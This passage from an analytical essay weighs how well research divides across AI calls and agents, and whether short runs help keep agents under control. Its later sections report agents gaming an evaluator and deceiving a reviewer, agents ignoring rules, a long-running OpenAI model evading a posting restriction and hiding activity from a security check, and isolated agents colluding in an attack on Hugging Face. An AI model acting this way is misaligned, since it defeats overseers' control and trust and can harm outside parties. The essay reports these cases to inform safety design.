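| Find pairs of entries that meet a condition | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 44 ($0.69) | 58 ($0.33) |

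\* Some or all of the inputs were too long for a single call.

The first two rows are weak evidence about divided judgement, because many of those inputs were too long for a single call and most of the improvement came from searching them with code. Calls on pieces of the input helped more in the last two rows, where the model had to interpret nearly every entry and the whole input fitted into a single call. The gain on the list task is uncertain because there were only 50 questions. The pairs task had only 20, but the difference there is too large to be due to chance.

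More levels of calls raised the GPT-5 system's score on the pairs task to 76, which partly supports Ought's hope that deeper trees can do more than shallow ones. But when Zhang and colleagues used the open model Qwen3-Coder throughout, the score on the list task fell from 48 with one level to 26 with two. Qwen3-Coder made many mistakes in its code, and with extra levels those mistakes had more chances to harm the result.

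How the model divided a task also mattered. In another test, GPT-5.2 worked on long problems made of interdependent parts. The recursive version did much better than a single call in logic and chess, but it solved only 5.6 per cent of the mathematics problems, compared with 26 per cent for the single call, and 11 per cent of the computer science problems, compared with 40. When the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems, the recursive version solved 32 per cent in mathematics and 46 per cent in computer science, more than the single call in both subjects.

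If a laboratory expects its imitation to work out how to divide a new problem, the imitation could answer every small question competently and still do badly because it chose the wrong questions.

Recursive models provide less protection than their small contexts suggest. The top call sees little text at a time, but it can open any part of the input and write the instructions for every call below it. To rely on narrow context for safety, the laboratory would have to restrict what the top call may open.

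### Which tasks gain from several agents

A laboratory can also give a task to a small team of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers together. In the second, one agent directed the rest. In the third, the agents discussed the task among themselves, and the fourth combined direction with discussion.

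| Task | Change in score with a team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information across many web pages | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks with many software tools | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line work on a computer | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing faults in software | −15% to −2% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, the average score rose from 0.35 for a single agent to 0.63 for a team with a director. In Minecraft, it fell from 0.57 to between 0.17 and 0.35. The results for software and command-line work come from only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team.

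In financial analysis, the agents could investigate separate things, but in Minecraft every move changes which materials are left for the next one. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted it. A directed team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two agents did nothing useful, since looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

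Work can divide well even when each step depends on the last. Each move in the Towers of Hanoi depends on the one before, but the puzzle divided perfectly because one short message contained everything the next call needed. A dependent step is hard to hand over when the next agent needs to know a lot about what happened before, or when nobody can predict what it will need. The Minecraft teams also divided their work poorly, so a better method might have reduced the loss.

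Kim and colleagues found that using a team of agents tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. If this holds for newer models, a laboratory that divides work for safety will lose more quality as its models improve. The rule is rough, though, because their statistical model explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance.

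In the study by Kim's group, teams failed tasks about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The study also gives much larger figures for the growth of errors, 17 times in teams whose members work separately and about 4 times in teams with a director, but these measure extra work caused by failures of coordination.

*Do More Agents Help?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on ten sets of tasks and likewise found that teams improved some results and worsened others. Its teams didn't all use the same number of tokens, so more computation may explain part of their success. Kim's study has a similar weakness because it limited single agents and teams to the same number of steps but let their token use differ.

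### The same amount of thinking

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) give single agents and teams the same limit on reasoning tokens. They also give a mathematical reason to expect the single agent to do better.

Suppose a single agent sees all the available information, *C*, while the last member of a team sees only *M*, the messages its teammates wrote after reading *C*. The single agent could write the same messages and use them exactly as the last member would, so its lowest possible error rate can't be higher than the last member's. In the notation of information theory, *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*), where *Y* is the right answer and *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

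This holds only if the agent makes perfect use of what it sees. Real models overlook things in long or confusing inputs, so a good set of messages may help more than the full text. This may be why GPT-5 scored almost zero on the pairs task even though it could read the entire list.

Tran and Kiela tested the idea on questions that require several facts in succession, using models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families. With a limit of 500 reasoning tokens, single agents averaged 39.0 per cent, teams that worked through steps in order averaged 37.6 per cent, and teams that answered separate subtasks in parallel averaged 34.2 per cent. The parallel teams are the closest to factored cognition, and they scored about five points below single agents, a loss similar to the one Radhakrishnan's group found with separate contexts.

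Teams did better than single agents with a limit of 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela say this is too little for any useful reasoning. At higher limits, they report that single agents did best or were statistically tied for best. Gemini 2.5 Pro looked like an exception on one set of questions at 500 tokens, where the step-by-step team scored 66 per cent and the single agent scored 60 per cent. But the limits didn't work reliably for the Gemini models. A single call tended to stop well short of its limit, so the team may have done more thinking.

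For a laboratory, this suggests that dividing a question will usually reduce accuracy somewhat if one call can handle the whole question, and may improve accuracy if it can't. But 500 tokens is less than a page of reasoning. A research project takes far more thought, produces its own evidence and often has no answer key. The equal-hours comparison suggested earlier for people would be more useful here, with both methods given the same number of tokens instead of hours, and experts judging the reports without knowing which method produced them.

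### One research project, marked up

The laboratory's project on deception contains both kinds of work. None of the experiments above tested a whole research project, so the markings below are judgements based on those experiments.

| Part of the project | Does it divide well? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which test to study | No | The choice depends on everything the laboratory knows, and there may be many good answers |
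| Finding out what others have published | Yes | Each call can read one paper and fill in a short form |
| Designing the trial | Partly | Calls can suggest or check single precautions, but these have to fit together |
| Running the test on 100 models | Yes | No run needs the result of another |
| Judging which models really deceived anyone | Yes, with long extracts | Each log is separate, but a sentence out of context can mislead |
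| Finding a proof about the test's error rate | Partly | One failed step may change the whole plan |
| Checking the finished proof | Yes | Each line depends only on earlier lines that the proof names |
| Explaining unexpected results | No | The clues may be in calls that nobody thought to compare |

Some parts of the literature check divide well and others don't. "Does this paper report how often the test flags honest models?" is an excellent subquestion, and a program can count the answers. But 50 papers may all have used the same flawed collection of logs, and each paper may mention this only in passing. As with the theme in the novel, whoever summarizes a single part has no good reason to include the detail that matters.

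The 100 test runs don't depend on one another, but the decision to continue depends on their results. If the first 20 show that the instructions confuse every model, the other 80 are a waste. The laboratory could do the runs in five batches of 20 and have someone review the results after each batch. Only these few reviews would need a wider view, and the runs themselves would stay as narrow as before.

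Checking a proof is the part of research most like the Towers of Hanoi, because each step has a definite answer and depends on known earlier lines. Somebody still has to check that the theorem is the right one, since a correct proof about independent errors is of little use to a laboratory whose models all fail together.

Noticing that two odd results have one cause is probably the hardest part of the work to divide. Suppose a technician updates the laboratory's software halfway through the trial, and the new version cuts off every answer at 250 words. In the earlier example, the deceptive models' answers averaged 310 words and scores rose by about 20 points for every 100 words, so the deceptive models tested after the update would score roughly 12 points lower. One call reports the lower scores, perhaps commenting that newer models hide deception better. Another, checking the logs' formatting,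 reports that some answers end mid-sentence.

Both reports are accurate. A researcher who had seen both and remembered the effect of length might suspect the software within minutes, but in the divided project no single call has all three facts.

The extra question suggested earlier, about anything odd in the material, would help if the laboratory gave all the notes to one reader. If 2 per cent of 10,000 calls report something, that reader would have 200 notes, or about 4,000 words at 20 words each. The laboratory could also assign a call to every possible pair of notes, but that would take 19,900 calls. Zhang's results show that models can search for pairs when told what to look for, but here nobody knows yet what the two notes have in common.

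This works only if the right details reach the list. If each of the two calls has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning its clue, both clues appear only 9 per cent of the time. A direct question, such as whether any answer stops mid-sentence, would work better, but someone would first have to think of asking it.

Whoever reads the list learns a lot about the project's weak points, the kind of knowledge that narrow context is supposed to keep from the imitation. But a person can read 4,000 words in about 20 minutes, so the laboratory can give this job to the researcher herself.

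## Observation: research agents in use

The research agents that developers now use are general-purpose language models with tools, not imitations of particular researchers. Observing them shows how much agents achieve in short and long runs, what they do when they can keep trying for hours, and whether agents that are supposed to work separately do so. Because they don't imitate anyone in particular, it can't show whether an imitation of a trusted person would keep that person's character.

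### How long a task an agent can complete

The best-known measure comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50 per cent time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an agent completes in half of its attempts. METR times people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs each agent six times on each task, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. In 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A later post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months, but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

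A time horizon measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person, not by how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that works four times as fast as a person can finish a four-hour task in a one-hour call. Limiting calls to an hour therefore restricts a laboratory less than it might seem.

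METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Horizons therefore measure the kind of work that is hardest to split into self-contained subquestions. However, METR's tasks resemble narrow calls in that they come with clear instructions, and the people METR times have as little background knowledge as a newly hired contractor.

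These measurements don't extend to a month of research. METR has warned since May 2026 that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In a note on its methods, METR (2026) adds that results depend more on analytical choices when models succeed on most of the tasks. Correcting one mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon because this would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A laboratory that plans to ask 10,000 subquestions would want to know about error rates far below 1 per cent.

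METR's results give some evidence about shared flaws. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on each mixed task and the laboratory can always recognise a success, one attempt per task completes 50 per cent of the tasks and five attempts complete about 66 per cent. Further attempts cannot raise the total above 67 per cent.

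### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed human intervention at least once. These figures are OpenAI's own, and an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded.

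High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people deciding what to do while several agents work on bounded pieces. This arrangement is roughly a shallow tree with a person at the top, though the pieces are much larger than Ought's and the person can step in before an agent finishes.

OpenAI's November update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents complete tasks without help. The last row of the table, calculated from those estimates, shows how often two shorter tasks would both succeed if their results were independent.

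| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Two tasks of 2 to 4 hours, both successful | 5% | 21% |

On these figures, an agent would be more likely to complete a six-hour task in one go than as two three-hour halves with a reset in between. Each half would need a success rate of about 59 per cent to match the undivided task. The comparison is rough because the two halves may succeed or fail together. If they always did, the divided task would succeed 46 per cent of the time instead of 21. The calculation also leaves out the chance for a person to correct the first half before the second begins, which may be the main benefit of dividing the work.

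Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges part of the improvement since March may come from a change in which tasks researchers delegate. Agents completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work which looks finished can need substantial correction.

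Infobae also reports that the researchers responsible for the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. An agent has to know a good deal about a problem to improve an idea in conversation, so a laboratory that gives its agents only narrow context would probably lose this kind of help first.

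### Fresh sessions and a shared forum

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built a system that resets its agents after every attempt. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and *sycophancy*, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate evaluator. It then began a fresh session with a memory file listing its past attempts and their scores. The agents could also read a survey of earlier research and a forum where they posted their results and code.

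For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved a model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. On the seven problems for which human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to revise it after a test, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Two of the study's three researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, so an independent replication would be useful.

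Resets suit this kind of work because a list of methods and scores contains most of what the next session needs, much as the position of the disks did in the Towers of Hanoi. Stricter isolation would probably have made the agents less effective. In a test on sycophancy by Chen's group, the agents achieved 23.3 per cent of the possible improvement with the forum and 17.1 per cent without it. Removing the literature survey lowered the share from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so these differences may be partly due to chance.

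Parallel copies also tended to try the same things. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the proposed methods trained the model on corrected versions of its own answers. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their scores, so the lack of variety did no obvious harm on problems with a clear measure of success. It could do more harm where the usual approach is wrong.

Fresh sessions didn't prevent misconduct. Chen's group checked 1,601 proposed methods and found cheating in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance. Other agents wrote training data that imitated the test, or disguised a forbidden plan to deceive the reviewer. At 2.4 per cent per method, a search through 150 methods has about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one attempt to cheat. The resubmissions probably depended on information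 that survived a reset, since an agent can't deliberately resubmit a model it knows nothing about. A memory file limited to failed methods might have prevented some resubmissions, but it would have given the agents less to build on.

Most research has no score to improve. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that safety research includes important tasks that people find hard to judge, and that automated work on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent intends harm. Short sessions offer little protection, because each one can repeat the same error. Chen and colleagues see another limit to their own approach. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing a single remedy might also take days. An agent could then try only a few ideas in the time it now takes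 to try hundreds.

### Six days on an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents much longer runs and questions without a score. They took the central research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Two agents, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, each received one question, six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and further credits for experiments. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

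Neither agent made good use of its time. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on weak experiments, and spent the remaining days writing a paper arguing that the thing it was looking for didn't exist. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Each agent could ask a separate copy of the model to review its paper. The reviewer saw only the finished document and the conference's review form. In fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Kirgis and colleagues can't say how good the reviewer's judgement was, because it never saw a paper that deserved acceptance. But its objections were good enough that the agents should have reconsidered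 their approach.

A laboratory could take that decision away from the agent that has spent days on the work. For example, after two rejections it could give the question and the data to a new model call, without the draft, and ask for a new approach. The agents in this experiment could start helpers with no knowledge of the failed attempts, but they rarely used them to begin again.

Kirgis's group found five cases in which a helper invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent, which had instructions to check the helpers' work, caught all five. This is encouraging for divided work, though the check depended on an agent with enough information about the project to recognise a false result.

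A software fault forced the researchers to restart one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times. They saw no difference between the two agents in the quality of the papers or the kinds of mistakes. But each restart directed the agent back to its project files, which contained the approach it had already chosen. With only two agents, working on different questions, the comparison is at most weak evidence that such restarts don't help.

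Both agents followed their instructions less closely as the runs went on. They acknowledged rules about how long to explore and then ignored them, and both exceeded the conference's page limit. This resembles the drift that other researchers have measured in simulations, although here it led to bad papers instead of harmful conduct. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the main agents hid or misreported experiments to make their results look better.

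They doubt that more time would have helped, because the main faults were in the choice of experiments and data. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, failed in similar ways. The evidence covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. The researchers also disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Even so, the results were poor enough to show that an agent can run for a long time and see the whole project without judging it well. A laboratory that limits its agents to short calls may therefore lose less good judgement than it would by limiting a human researcher in the same way.

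### What persistence makes possible

Long runs have caused more serious problems than bad papers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company designed to work alone for very long periods and used internally. The model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. It also behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests, developed for shorter runs, failed to reveal.

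Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses. The benchmark's public instructions, which the model also had, asked for results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted the results there as well. In another case, it tried to obtain private solutions from other systems and hid what it was doing from a security check.

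A one-hour limit might narrowly have prevented the GitHub post, but a two-hour limit would not have. The one-hour limit would have helped only if the next call had not inherited notes on what the previous one had tried. A hundred short calls also give a model a hundred new chances to find a weakness, so a laboratory has to repair weaknesses however long its runs are.

OpenAI suspended use of the model and made four kinds of change, none of which limited how long it could run. It wrote new tests based on the incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, which kept its behaviour acceptable for longer. It gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing and more control over it. It also added a monitor that examines the whole run and can pause it, because a series of actions may be unacceptable even when each one looks harmless. A project made of short calls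 needs a similar monitor, since three reasonable requests could together produce a fraudulent report in the earlier example.

OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier incidents with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The company judged the missed actions to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over several weeks. These are the company's own assessments, and it gives no rates that would allow a comparison with shorter runs.

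### Agents that were supposed to be alone

On 20 July, the day it published that account, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training because it had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. METR (2026) later investigated a related attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

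Votes and resets both lose much of their value if copies can pass one another messages, so a laboratory can't assume that calls are independent just because it started them separately. It could test for leaks by placing a different harmless phrase in each call's input and searching the other calls' outputs for it. A match would prove that information had leaked, but the lack of one would be weaker evidence of independence, since agents may share information without repeating the phrase.

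### The pressure to allow longer runs

If longer runs produce more research, a developer that forbids them may fall behind its competitors, though how far depends on the work. Chen's agents did well with fresh sessions, and Kirgis's agents gained little from having six days to work, so in mid-2026 a limit on run length might have held a developer back only a little on either kind of project. The Erdős result suggests that long runs are more valuable in mathematics, although OpenAI doesn't say whether many shorter runs could have found the same answer.

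As models improve, a fixed time limit excludes more of the tasks they can do. Suppose an agent has a horizon of four human hours and can do four human hours of work in a one-hour call. A one-hour limit then excludes few tasks that the agent could do reliably. If the horizon grows tenfold in a year and the agent works no faster, the limit excludes every indivisible task that takes between four and 40 human hours. The developer could keep up by doubling the permitted time every three and a half months, but that would steadily weaken the protection.

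In its own survey, OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. These trades were hypothetical, and were for having agents at all rather than for longer runs. But if shorter runs removed a quarter of that value, the loss would be like giving up a tenth of the team.

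Developers have sometimes accepted such drawbacks temporarily. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it tightened the security rules for Astra. The following week, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the training work OpenAI analysed. Other models received 17.2 per cent more, which made up for about 85 per cent of the reduction. If a limit on long runs covered only some models, researchers might similarly move their long projects to the others.

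An industry-wide rule would remove the disadvantage of being cautious alone. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Run length would be hard to regulate, though. Chen's agents began a fresh session every round, but their memory files and forum connected up to 48 hours of work. A developer could similarly obey a one-hour limit and still have, in effect, a run of several weeks, unless the rule also restricted what passes between sessions.

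As of late November 2026, no leading developer appears to have announced a general limit on how long agents can run. Developers' new limits mostly restrict what agents can access. According to ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*, OpenAI has removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models, and Anthropic has removed it from internal tests. OpenAI says the persistent agents it uses internally work in closed environments, with automatic review and detailed records of what they do.

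Several American banks are also shortening the time an agent may work on its own and limiting how many operations it may carry out, according to Mediafax's *Băncile americane, în alertă din cauza inteligenței artificiale*, which cites Reuters. Such limits are probably easier for a bank to adopt than for an AI developer. Checking a suspicious transaction is a short task with a fairly definite answer, and the bank pays for many of the agent's mistakes. A developer may lose a discovery by stopping a research run early, but if the run continues and goes wrong, another company may suffer much of the damage.
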